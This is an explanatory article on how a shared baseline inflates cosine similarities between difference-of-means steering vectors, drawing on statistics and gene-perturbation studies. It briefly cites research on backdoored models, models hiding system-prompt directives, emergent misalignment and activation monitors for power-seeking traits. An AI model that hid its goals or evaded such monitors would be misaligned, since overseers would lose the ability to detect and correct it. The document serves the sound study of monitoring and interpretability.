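# Shared-baseline offsets in difference-of-means steering vectors

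## What steering vectors are and what they are measured against

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it writes, to change the output. To make one, researchers usually run the model under two conditions, such as with and without an instruction to be rude, average its internal state in each, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference represents rudeness in that model. Researchers can also compare the vectors for different traits, for example to see how close rudeness is to dishonesty inside the model.

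A difference-of-means vector depends on the second condition, which is subtracted, as much as on the first. If fifty trait vectors all come from subtracting the same neutral condition, anything peculiar to that condition affects all fifty.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it holds a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on removing hidden backdoors from models, describes the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before that layer, a contribution from attention (which brings in information from earlier tokens), and a contribution from a small feed-forward network that works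 on each token separately. An activation is the list at one layer and one token, and can be pictured as an arrow from zero to a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

Since layers keep adding, the arrows tend to get longer. Across the five layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examines, their average length grows about threefold in GPT-J and nearly ninefold in Llama, two openly available models. At the same layer GPT-J's activations can also be many times longer than Llama's. Raw lengths are therefore a poor basis for comparison, and most work compares directions instead, using cosine similarity:

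cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. So a cosine of 0.3 between two trait vectors needs an explanation, which may have nothing to do with the traits.

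### From activations to a trait vector

A single activation mostly reflects what the text is about at that point, which is why difference-of-means methods average over many activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that the main directions separating one character from another account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary assistant answers. The rest probably reflects content and syntax.

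Lu and colleagues used a procedure typical of the larger studies. They chose 275 characters, from *editor* to *leviathan*, and wrote five system prompts for each (a system prompt is the instruction a developer places before the conversation). The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per character. They used a second model to filter out answers in which the first had not really taken on the character, then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers. They also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the model without an assigned character, some with no system prompt and some with a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

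*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reads the activation at only the last token of the input, just before the answer begins, instead of averaging over the answer. The choice of token matters because activations differ between tokens. In the two models that *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measures, the activation at the first token is about fourteen times as long as a typical later one, and it is the same whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

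With an average for each condition, the rest is one line. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, give the standard definition of a difference-of-means vector: the mean activation over prompts that express a concept, minus the mean over prompts that do not. For a trait this is

v(trait) = m(trait) − m(baseline)

where m is the mean activation in a condition, a condition is one way of prompting the model, and the baseline is whichever condition supplies the mean that researchers subtract. The result is a trait vector, a name that also covers vectors for roles and emotions.

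Researchers steer a model by replacing an activation x with x + αv during generation, where the number α sets the strength. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, did this at every step after the prompt, first rescaling the vector to a fixed fraction of the model's typical activation length. To check their code, they built a vector for French by subtracting the average activation for answers under the default prompt from the average for answers under an instruction to always answer in French. Adding it to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produced clean and coherent French in 77% of answers, although the prompt didn't mention French. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same procedure shifted the language but badly degraded the text. They mainly studied occupations such as lawyer, cashier and athlete. On Qwen, steering with an occupation's vector raised the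 share of answers that a judging model scored as coherent and fully in role from 9% to 32%. A random vector of the same size made no reliable difference.

So these vectors can carry real information about what the researchers had in mind. That does not rule out their carrying something else too.

### Why raw averages all look alike

The activations of language models cluster far from zero. The centre of that cluster, the average activation over broad text, is the global mean. Because of this offset, we cannot skip the subtraction and compare the mean under an "evil" prompt directly with the mean under a "lazy" one.

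Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured how far from the origin the activations cluster in three models trained on code. They divided the length of the mean activation by the average length of the individual activations. This ratio would be near 0 if the activations pointed in random directions and 1 if they all pointed the same way. It was between 0.85 and 0.99 at every layer of every model. If all the activations had equal length, the average cosine between two random ones would be the square of this ratio. The measurements are close to this, since 0.85 squared is 0.72 and the lowest average cosine they found between randomly paired programs was 0.74.

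Models trained for ordinary chat show the same pattern. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports average cosines between unrelated questions ranging from 0.79 to 0.98 across ten models. At the top of that range, a raw cosine of 0.99 is only about halfway from unrelated to identical. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) reports the same shared component in both shallow and deep layers, and from early in training.

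A toy case with three numbers per activation shows the effect. Suppose the mean activation is (10, 1, 0) under one prompt and (10, 0, 1) under another. The 10 is the global mean, and the 1s are what each prompt contributes. The two contributions are at right angles, yet the cosine between the two means is 100/101, or 0.99. For real prompts, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues report a similar cosine of 0.98 to 0.99 between activations under a role prompt and under the default prompt. The difference between those activations, which contains all the information a trait vector can carry about the trait, was about a tenth as long as a typical activation.

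### What subtraction leaves behind

Subtracting a baseline is meant to remove the 10. In the toy case, subtracting (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0, as it should be. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) proposed this remedy in general form, using an average over training text as the baseline.

If the baseline is instead (9, 0, 0), the subtraction leaves (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. A baseline of (11, 0, 0) also gives 0.5. The large component disappears only if both sides of the subtraction contain exactly the same amount of it. A mismatch of one part in ten, in either direction, is enough to make two unrelated vectors look fairly close, because the part the researcher wants to see is only about a tenth of the whole.

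There is little reason to expect the global mean, which averages over broad text, to exactly match the mean of any actual condition. A condition's mean depends on the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), the system prompt, and the kind of answer that follows. Park and colleagues left template and system-prompt tokens out of their averages because tokens common to every input can obscure the question they wanted to study. Text length can also matter a good deal. When Diera and colleagues compared programs in eleven programming languages with English descriptions of the same problems, a language's apparent closeness to English followed the average length of its programs, with a rank correlation that reached 0.96 at some layers of one model.

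The oversized first token can distort a steering vector if a researcher averages over all the tokens of the prompt. Suppose the trait prompt has 40 tokens and the default has 20. A first-token activation fourteen times the usual length contributes 14/40, or 0.35 of an ordinary activation, to the first average and 14/20, or 0.7, to the second. Subtracting the averages leaves a residue of 0.35 along a direction that is the same for every prompt, which is over three times the size of the role differences that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found. Averaging over the answer alone avoids this problem but does not correct for differences in how the answers are written.

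### Three prompts and one default

Suppose a researcher wants steering vectors for "evil", "lazy" and "cheerful". She writes a system prompt for each, telling the model that it is an evil assistant who wants to do harm, a lazy one who does the bare minimum, or a relentlessly cheerful one. Her baseline is the default prompt, which tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. She asks the model the same questions under all four prompts, averages its activations over the answers for each prompt, and subtracts the default mean from each of the other three.

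The prompts for the evil, lazy and cheerful vectors all give the model a character to play, and the default does not, or at least not an unusual one. Answers in character probably differ from ordinary answers in tone and length, whatever the character is. The questions are the same throughout, so their content should largely cancel, but a character instruction is present on only one side of each subtraction, so its effect remains in all three vectors.

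There is also some evidence that the default is an unusually off-centre baseline. Lu and colleagues located the model's ordinary assistant behaviour among their several hundred character vectors. Along the main direction of variation, it lay within 3% of the full range from one end, while on the next nine directions it was well inside the range. Vectors from a point at the edge of a set to points inside it tend to share a direction. Some of that shared component may well be meaningful (Lu and colleagues interpret the main direction as how assistant-like the model is being), but it doesn't represent evil or laziness.

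### What hangs on the cosines

One reason to compare trait vectors is emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on questions unrelated to that task. One possible explanation is that a model's good and bad dispositions lie along a single axis, so that pushing the model towards one fault pushes it towards all of them. Cosines between trait vectors might reveal such an axis. Nghiem and colleagues compared seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They found positive cosines within the desirable group and within the undesirable group, and cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 between the two groups. They built each vector by subtracting prompts against a trait from prompts for it, so no common default entered all seven vectors, which rules out the simplest form of the shared-baseline problem in their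 case.

Other researchers have drawn broad conclusions from such cosines. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and attributes them to cultural stereotypes in the training text rather than to flaws in the vectors. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) takes correlated trait directions as a sign that personality-related language occupies a shared geometric space. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It finds in Qwen2.5-7B the same social and intellectual axes that psychologists find in people's judgements of one another, and infers that the structure is latent in language. These interpretations may be right, but a component common to two vectors can produce a positive cosine by itself. How much the cosine of 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless" reveals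 about stereotypes therefore depends on what the two vectors have in common besides the traits.

The vectors also have practical uses. Nghiem and colleagues track a model's position along their seven directions during further training. On datasets not used for calibration, their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Lu and colleagues track conversations along their assistant direction and hold the activations within a normal range when the model drifts, which reduced harmful and bizarre answers. Such a monitor can work even if nobody knows exactly what its direction represents. But if a model's activation along an "evil" vector rises, the person monitoring it will want to know whether the model is turning evil or only playing a character.

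Suppose the researcher with the three prompts finds a cosine of 0.6 between the vectors for "evil" and "lazy". She should check "cheerful" before concluding that the model has a single direction for being bad. If "cheerful" also has a cosine of 0.6 with "evil", badness is a poor explanation for either number.

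## How one baseline puts the same component into every vector

If the vectors for "evil", "lazy" and "cheerful" all have cosines of about 0.6 with one another, there are two mundane explanations to rule out. The character prompts may share something that the default prompt lacks, or the researcher may have averaged too few default answers, so that the same sampling error went into all three subtractions. Either would put the same component into every vector, but averaging more default answers reduces only the sampling error.

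### The arithmetic of a shared offset

Start with unlimited answers, so that every average is exact. The mean activation under trait prompt i then has three parts:

m_i = g + c + t_i

Here g is the global mean, c is whatever all the trait prompts add regardless of the trait, and t_i is what trait i alone adds. The baseline has no trait, but it has a context of its own:

m_0 = g + c_0

Subtracting one from the other gives

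v_i = m_i − m_0 = (c − c_0) + t_i = s + t_i

The global mean cancels. The vector s = c − c_0 is the shared offset, which is the same for every trait because it does not depend on i. It is zero only if the baseline prompt matches the trait prompts in everything but the trait. The rest of the steering vector, t_i, is specific to the trait. Brain-imaging researchers split patterns of brain activity into common and specific parts in much the same way.

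The split between c and t_i is partly a convention, because adding a fixed vector to c and subtracting it from every t_i leaves all the means unchanged. It is convenient to choose c so that the t_i average to zero over the traits in the study, which makes s the average of all the trait vectors. With this choice, s also includes anything the traits really have in common, though the arithmetic is the same whatever s represents. For example, if every trait on the list is a vice, s includes vice.

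Multiplying two of the vectors together gives four terms:

v_i · v_j = |s|² + s·t_i + s·t_j + t_i·t_j

If the trait-specific parts are at right angles to s and to each other, the last three terms are zero. Each vector's squared length is |s|² + |t_i|², by Pythagoras. When the trait-specific parts also have equal lengths, the cosine is

cos(v_i, v_j) = |s|² / (|s|² + |t|²)

The right-hand side is the shared fraction, f, which is the proportion of a vector's squared length that lies along the shared offset. The vectors for two unrelated traits therefore have a cosine of f. If their shared fractions differ, the cosine is the geometric mean, √(f_i f_j).

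Traits may of course be related. With equal lengths, and trait-specific parts still at right angles to s, the formula becomes

cos(v_i, v_j) = f + (1 − f) cos(t_i, t_j)

For exact opposites, whose trait-specific parts have a cosine of −1, this is 2f − 1.

| Length of s relative to t | Cosine between unrelated traits (= shared fraction) | Cosine between exact opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.88 |
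| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The toy case with baselines of 9 and 11 belongs in the row for 1, because the offset was one unit long in either direction and the trait-specific parts were also one unit long. An offset only half as long as the trait-specific parts gives vectors for unrelated traits a cosine of 0.2, far above the few hundredths expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions. When the offset is twice as long as the trait-specific parts, even vectors for opposite traits look closely related.

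A single cosine isn't enough to tell which case applies. The researcher's 0.6 between "evil" and "lazy" could come from a shared fraction of 0.6 and unrelated traits, a fraction of 0.5 and mildly related traits (with a cosine of 0.2 between their specific parts), or a fraction of 0.8 and exactly opposite traits.

### How large the offset is in some real vectors

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built vectors for two rival moral theories. One was Kantian deontology, in which an act is right or wrong depending on the principle behind it, and the other was act utilitarianism, in which only the effect on people's wellbeing counts. They compared an instruction to apply one of the theories with a neutral instruction to give a decision and its reasons, in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. With only two vectors, the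 averaging convention makes the trait-specific parts exact opposites, d and −d, so the vectors are s + d and s − d. The specific part d accounted for 5–8% of the squared length. By the formula for opposites, that corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between the two vectors.

For two vectors, a large shared fraction is equivalent to a high cosine, so Xu and Sun needed separate evidence about what s was. They also recorded activations under an instruction that asked for an ethical framework to be applied but didn't name one. In every model, s was closer to the effect of that instruction than to that of a non-moral filler paragraph. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, built the same way, had much less in common. It seems that s here is mostly the effect of the request to apply some framework, and that this kind of subtraction doesn't always produce such a large offset.

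The occupation vectors of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues come closer to the three-prompt example, because all six share one default prompt. Between 36% and 76% of each vector's squared length lay along the average of the six on Qwen, and between 65% and 84% on Llama. If the occupation-specific parts were at right angles, two roles with the same fraction would have a cosine equal to that fraction. But the six specific parts average to zero, so their cosine with one another averages −0.2. This lowers the estimated cosine from 0.65 to about 0.58 for two roles at the bottom of the Llama range, and from 0.84 to about 0.81 for two at the top. By the same correction, a fraction of 17%, or one sixth, would indicate no offset, and the lowest figure on either model is about twice that.

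The spread on Qwen also shows that the formula is an idealisation. If an occupation's answers resemble the default ones, its specific part may point partly against s, in which case its vector will contain less of the offset than the others do.

### Sampling error in the baseline

Real averages come from a limited number of answers. Let σ² be the total scatter in a condition, meaning the average squared distance between the activation for one answer and the condition's true mean. An average over n independent answers misses the true mean by an error e_i with an expected squared length of σ²/n. The baseline average, over n_0 answers, misses by e_0, with an expected squared length of σ²/n_0. The vector that the researcher actually obtains is

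v_i = s + t_i + e_i − e_0

Each trait has its own e_i, but every vector contains the same e_0 because the researcher computed the baseline average once and subtracted it every time.

Suppose the prompts have no effect at all, so that s and every t_i are zero. The product of two vectors is then |e_0|² plus terms that average to zero, and the expected squared length of each vector is σ²/n + σ²/n_0. The cosine comes out at about

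(σ²/n_0) / (σ²/n + σ²/n_0) = n / (n + n_0)

With equal sample sizes, the formula gives 0.5. The scatter cancels out, so the result is the same for noisy and quiet activations. Comparing fifty meaningless prompts with one default, using a hundred answers for each, would give 1,225 pairwise cosines of around 0.5. They would cluster tightly if the scatter spreads over many directions, and more loosely if most of it lies along a few.

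Statisticians have allowed for this correlation since 1955, when Charles Dunnett published a test for comparing several treatments with one control. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026), in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, go through the derivation. When the samples are independent, the shared control mean is the only source of covariance between two treatment-minus-control differences, and that covariance is σ²/n_0. The correlation is

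[(n_0/n_i + 1)(n_0/n_j + 1)]^(−1/2)

which reduces to n/(n + n_0) when the treatment groups are equally large. Dunnett's test takes this into account in deciding how big a difference has to be. For nine treatments and a known variance, the one-sided 95% threshold is 2.42 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single treatment. Nine independent comparisons would require 2.53.

Dunnett's correlation describes how a single outcome would behave over many repetitions of an experiment. A trait vector's thousands of coordinates behave somewhat like those repetitions, so the correlation appears as a cosine within one experiment. The value of 0.5 also assumes that answers vary equally in every condition. If default answers vary less than answers in character, the expected cosine falls below 0.5.

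### A worked example

If the total scatter per answer is 100, an average over 25 answers has an error with a squared length of 100/25 = 4. Suppose that each trait-specific part also has a squared length of 4, and that the two traits are unrelated and there is no offset. Each vector then has a squared length of 4 (trait-specific part) + 4 (error in the trait average) + 4 (error in the baseline average) = 12. The two vectors share only the baseline error, so their expected cosine is 4/12, or 0.33. With 400 baseline answers, the squared length of the baseline error falls to 0.25 and the expected cosine to 0.25/8.25, or 0.03.

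The last column of the table repeats the calculation with an offset as long as the trait-specific parts.

| Answers per trait (n) | Baseline answers (n_0) | Cosine with no offset | Cosine with \|s\|² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 400 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Collecting more answers for the traits but not for the baseline makes the problem worse. The cosine rises from 0.33 to 0.48 because the larger trait samples remove the errors specific to each vector, which had been diluting the shared one. A large baseline sample nearly eliminates the sampling error but leaves s unchanged. The 0.35 in the second row is below 0.50 only because of noise in the trait averages, which disappears as the trait samples grow, so it doesn't indicate a smaller offset.

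When a clinical trial divides a fixed number of patients between one control group and k treatment groups, comparisons with the control are most precise if the control group is √k times as large as each treatment group. *Bayesian sample sizes for exploratory clinical trials comparing multiple experimental treatments* (2014) applies this ratio to four treatments, which makes the control group twice as large as each treatment group and gives a correlation of 1/3 between any two comparisons. For fifty traits, the ratio would be about 7 and the correlation 0.12. Default answers from a language model are much easier to collect than data from patients, so there is little reason to stop at a ratio of 7.

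### Asking every condition the same questions

So far, each condition has had its own random sample of questions. Most researchers instead ask the model the same questions under every prompt, as Lu and colleagues did with their 240. Using the same questions changes which variation in the activations adds noise to the difference of means.

Ivanchenko and Yamnenko analyse the equivalent design in experiments where every subject receives every treatment as well as the control. Some subjects score high whatever they receive, which raises the treatment mean and the control mean equally and so cancels in the subtraction. With prompts, the questions correspond to subjects and the prompts to treatments. A question about tax law shifts the activations towards tax law under every prompt, and the subtraction removes that shift. Only the variation that remains contributes to the error.

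If the prompts have no effect, the expected cosine is still 0.5 with equal samples, because the shared and separate errors shrink by the same factor. If there are real trait effects, the smaller errors are less important relative to those effects. Suppose 80 of the 100 units of scatter come from differences between questions and 20 from random variation between answers to the same question. There is no offset, and the squared trait length is still 4.

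| Questions for the traits and the baseline | Expected cosine between unrelated traits |
|---|---|
| A separate random 25 for every condition | 0.33 |
| The same 25 for every condition | 0.14 |
| The same 25 for all traits, a different 25 for the baseline | 0.60 |
| The same 25 for all traits; those and 375 others for the baseline | 0.39 |
| The same 25 for every condition, with 16 baseline answers to each | 0.01 |

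The fourth and fifth designs both use 400 baseline answers, with very different results. In the fourth, all the traits share 25 questions that happen to differ from the average of the baseline's 400, and that difference goes into every vector. So the extra baseline answers should be to the same questions used for the traits.

If the default model responds unusually to a few questions, for example by refusing ones that every character answers, repeating those questions sixteen times won't average out the effect. That would require a larger set of questions, shared by all conditions.

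### The same problem in gene experiments

Biologists have run into both problems on a large scale. In a gene-perturbation experiment, they switch individual genes off or on in different cells, leave other cells as controls, and measure how active thousands of genes are in each cell. They usually represent the effect of a perturbation as the mean activity profile of the perturbed cells minus that of the controls. This difference has the same form as a trait vector, with the controls as the shared baseline.

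Machine-learning models are trained to predict these effects for genes that nobody has perturbed yet, and they are usually scored by the correlation between the predicted and observed change from control. A simple alternative is to predict the same average change for every gene. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models on ten datasets. For unseen single genes, the average scored higher than all three models on every dataset. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) reports that the average scored 0.267 on 509 unseen perturbations, while GEARS, a widely used neural network, scored 0.076.

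A constant prediction can score above zero because every vector s + t_i contains s. The average of all the vectors is s, and its cosine with any one of them is √f. Correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own mean, so the two are closely related. A shared fraction of only 7% therefore gives a score of about 0.27.

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) investigated why the constant prediction does well. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets, and in each they gave every perturbed cell the same extra shift relative to the controls. This shift was the average difference between perturbed and control cells in a published dataset, multiplied by a number β between 0 and 2. A β of 0 means a perfectly centred control, and a β of 1 reproduces the mismatch in the published data. In effect, β sets the length of s. Each perturbation also raised or lowered a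 random selection of genes by a fixed factor, which supplies the t_i. The number of control cells ranged from 10 to 8,192.

They then repeated what they could on two commonly used real datasets. Norman19 contains cells with one or two genes activated, and Replogle22 covers repression of genes across the genome. The table gives the correlation between each setting and the score of the constant prediction.

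| Setting | Simulation | Norman19 | Replogle22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control bias, β | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Number of control cells, n_0 | −0.48 | −0.64 | −0.74 |
| Cells per perturbation, n | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Strength of each gene effect | −0.32 | – | – |

The signs of the coefficients all agree with the formulas. The score rises with a longer offset and with more cells per perturbation, which reduce the diluting noise. It falls with stronger specific effects and more control cells. The sizes of the coefficients are less informative because they depend on the range over which Mejia and colleagues varied each setting.

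The test of β on real data is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can adjust the bias of real control cells, so Mejia and colleagues calculated shifted control means along a line from the mean of all perturbed cells, through the actual control mean, to twice that distance. Moving a reference point away from a cluster makes the directions to its members more alike, and this follows almost entirely from geometry. The result does show that real perturbations don't differ enough to hide the effect. The researchers tested n_0 more directly, by discarding control cells at random.

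Adding control cells beyond about 1,000 brought diminishing returns. Mejia and colleagues conclude that more control cells can reduce the bias but not eliminate it. In our notation, e_0 shrinks towards zero while s does not change.

Nicol, Shivakumar and Irizarry (2026), in *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction*, focus on the sampling error. They split the control cells into separate groups so that the two changes being compared no longer share e_0. In published datasets, this substantially reduced scores that researchers had credited to biology. The inflation had been worst where there were few control cells. Splitting the default answers between two trait vectors would work the same way, but it would not remove s, because both halves come from the same default prompt. *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray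 studies* describes a statistical correction instead. The limma software package's genas function estimates what the correlation between two effects would be without measurement error, including when both effects share control samples.

A larger sample can make a real shared component more visible. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) examines perturbations that have no effect but whose cells share ancestors across two random halves. As the number of cells per half rose from 23 to 92, the correlation between the halves rose from 0.08 to 0.24, because the noise fell while the shared component hardly changed.

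Mejia and colleagues propose subtracting the mean of all perturbed cells instead of the control mean. Each vector then becomes t_i minus the average of the t_i, and both s and e_0 drop out. Predicting the average for every gene now amounts to predicting no change, and it can never get above zero on the new score, which measures how much of the variation between genes a prediction explains. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, keep the old vectors but subtract the constant prediction's score from every model's score. The best of their simple methods still beat the constant prediction by 2.31 percentage points in one cell line but showed no detectable advantage in another.

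The new reference also removes any real effect that the perturbations share, because such an effect lies entirely in s. For example, in one of the datasets that Viñas Torné and colleagues examined, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of controls. They attribute the gap to chromosome damage, which many different perturbations cause and which stops these cells from dividing.

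## What in prompts and templates produces the offset

In the gene experiments, the stalled cell cycle is known to have caused part of the offset. For trait vectors, the equivalent question is what makes the average in-character answer differ from the average default answer. Possible causes include the text before the answer, how the model writes once it has a character, and which tokens and answers the researcher averages. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

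### The system prompt and the template

Most trait vectors come from averages over the answer alone, but the system prompt can still affect them because each answer token attends to the prompt. The same sentence therefore produces different activations after different prompts.

Having any system prompt has some average effect, p. The offset contains all of p if the baseline has no system prompt, and p cancels if every condition has one. Lu and colleagues collected equal numbers of default answers under five conditions, four with bland system prompts and one with none. Their default mean therefore contains about four fifths of p, and a vector built against it would contain the remaining fifth.

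Some evidence suggests that models represent their relation to the system prompt quite strongly. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) looked for a direction that represents hiding a particular goal, and found that it represented whether the model refers to its system prompt at all. Both of their conditions had a system prompt, so this result does not measure p, but it illustrates how a contrast meant to isolate one kind of content can pick up something about instructions in general.

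The chat template can also add text that the researcher never wrote. Llama 3.1's template puts a date header in every system message, and the header cancels only if both conditions have a system message. Qwen2.5's template has a built-in line stating the model's identity, which a custom system prompt replaces. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues kept that line in their default condition but lost it in all six role conditions, so it is part of c_0 but not of c. They warn that their Qwen vectors may partly represent the line's absence.

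The missing identity line is probably not the main source of the offset in that study. Llama has no built-in identity line, yet the shared fractions were larger on Llama than on Qwen. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Being told to play anyone at all

Following an instruction to take on a character may have its own effect, whatever the character is. Xu and Sun's ethical prompts behaved in roughly this way, since an instruction to apply an unnamed framework moved the activations in much the same direction as instructions that named one.

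For characters, the closest evidence comes from *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, are easier to interpret than the raw numbers. They ran Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, without a character and as four characters: a janitor in a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. For two thirds of the inputs, the conditions differed only in a one-line system prompt beginning "You are".

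The four characters retained a core of features that the model also uses as the assistant. They also had an immersive state, which the default assistant usually lacks, and content specific to each character. This resembles the decomposition in the previous section. The core appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels, the immersive state belongs in s, and the content about dogs or teaching belongs in t_i.

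The immersive state depends on more than the prompt's wording. It also appears when the model writes a story, and sometimes with no character prompt at all, if the user expresses strong emotion. Danilov and colleagues tested the effect of wording separately, because a feature that is active just after the user's turn might be responding to the literal words "You are". They changed these words to "You're" or "Respond as" and discarded any feature that was then active in fewer than 40% of samples. For trait vectors, Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts per character, which similarly reduces the effect of any one phrasing, but not of phrasing that all character prompts share.

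The size of the shared core also limits how different the two conditions can be. At the three layers Danilov and colleagues examined, the assistant and the characters had 30, 44 and 24 features in common, while the assistant and the story condition had only 1, 7 and 4. So by this measure, a model playing a dog is much closer to the assistant than a model writing a story is. That may be less true of larger models or longer character prompts.

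### Length, format and style

If all the characters write more loosely than the default assistant, or all avoid bullet points, that difference goes into every vector.

Answer length can affect the average even if no individual token's activation changes, because a token that occurs once per answer has less weight in a longer answer's average. For example, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues include the end-of-turn token in their averages, and it makes up 1% of a 100-token answer but 0.4% of a 250-token one. This difference is harmless unless the token's activation has an unusually large norm, as the first token's does.

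They found little sign that the direction shared by their six roles reflects answer length. Within a role, its correlation with length was between 0.10 and 0.20, which accounts for at most 4% of the variation. However, every prompt in both conditions ended with the same request for a few bullets or short paragraphs. This presumably kept the answers similar in length, so the result may not carry over to studies that leave the format open.

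Llama named its role in about a quarter of its role-prompted answers, with openings like "As a corporate M&A lawyer", while Qwen almost never did. Such an opening is partly specific to the role (the word "lawyer") and partly common to all roles (the announcement itself). Rebuilding the Llama vectors without the answers that named the role changed the lawyer and athlete vectors, but every vector remained closest to its own role.

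Lu and colleagues have broader evidence that the text matters. They took answers that Gemma 2 27B had written in character and ran them through the base version of the model, which was not trained as an assistant. The three main directions of variation between characters had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the corresponding directions in the assistant version, and the default answers again lay at one end of the first direction. The base model, which only read the answers, thus separates the characters in much the same way as the model that wrote them. Lu and colleagues conclude that these directions exist before assistant training. The result also fits a weaker interpretation, that the directions mostly describe kinds of text.

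### Which tokens and which answers

Reading the activations at a different place can also change a vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as accepting changes to the model's goals. For each behaviour, they built vectors from the same 250 questions in seven prompt formats.

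The formats were the seven possible combinations of three ingredients:

- an instruction for or against the behaviour
- five worked examples for or against it
- an answer already appended to the question, such as "A" or "Yes"

The activation was read at the appended answer if the format included one, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs its choice.

| Formats compared | Cosine between vectors for the same behaviour |
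|---|---|
| Any two of the seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Two without an appended answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Two with an appended answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Two with an appended answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |

The lowest cosines must therefore come from pairs in which only one format had the answer appended. Braun and colleagues' explanation is that choosing an answer requires different computations from continuing after one. Sampling error does not explain the low cosines, because vectors from repeated draws of 200 to 500 examples in the same format had cosines above 0.99.

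If two formats share only the behaviour, a cosine of 0.07 between their vectors would mean that the behaviour makes up only about 7% of each vector's squared length, by the formula for unrelated vectors with a shared part. The true share may be higher, since the model may represent the behaviour differently at the two positions. Either way, much of a vector can depend on the format. Still, no format was clearly better for steering. All seven shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, but each shifted roughly a third of individual answers the wrong way.

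These were two-sided contrasts with the same format on both sides, so the format partly cancels. Braun and colleagues also compared formats for one behaviour rather than behaviours within one format. Their result shows that format can dominate a vector's direction, but it doesn't measure the size of any component that different traits share.

The choice of answers can also introduce an offset. Lu and colleagues label an answer as fully in character only if the model does not mention being an AI, but they don't apply this requirement to default answers. Any default answer that begins by saying it comes from a language model therefore adds to the difference between the two averages for every character.

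Filtering can also undo the benefit of using the same questions in every condition. If the model refuses some questions under most character prompts, filtering removes those questions from the character averages but not from the default average, so their content no longer cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the default activation for the same question from the activation for each answer they keep.

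### Leaving the assistant

By default, a chat model answers as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, and any character prompt moves it at least slightly away from that. This shift is the candidate explanation for the offset with the most evidence, because Lu and colleagues studied it directly in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The vectors came from the characters, questions and answers described in the first section. A judging model separated answers in which the answering model fully took on the character from those in which it still identified as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. Each group with at least ten answers gave one vector, so a character could have two, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

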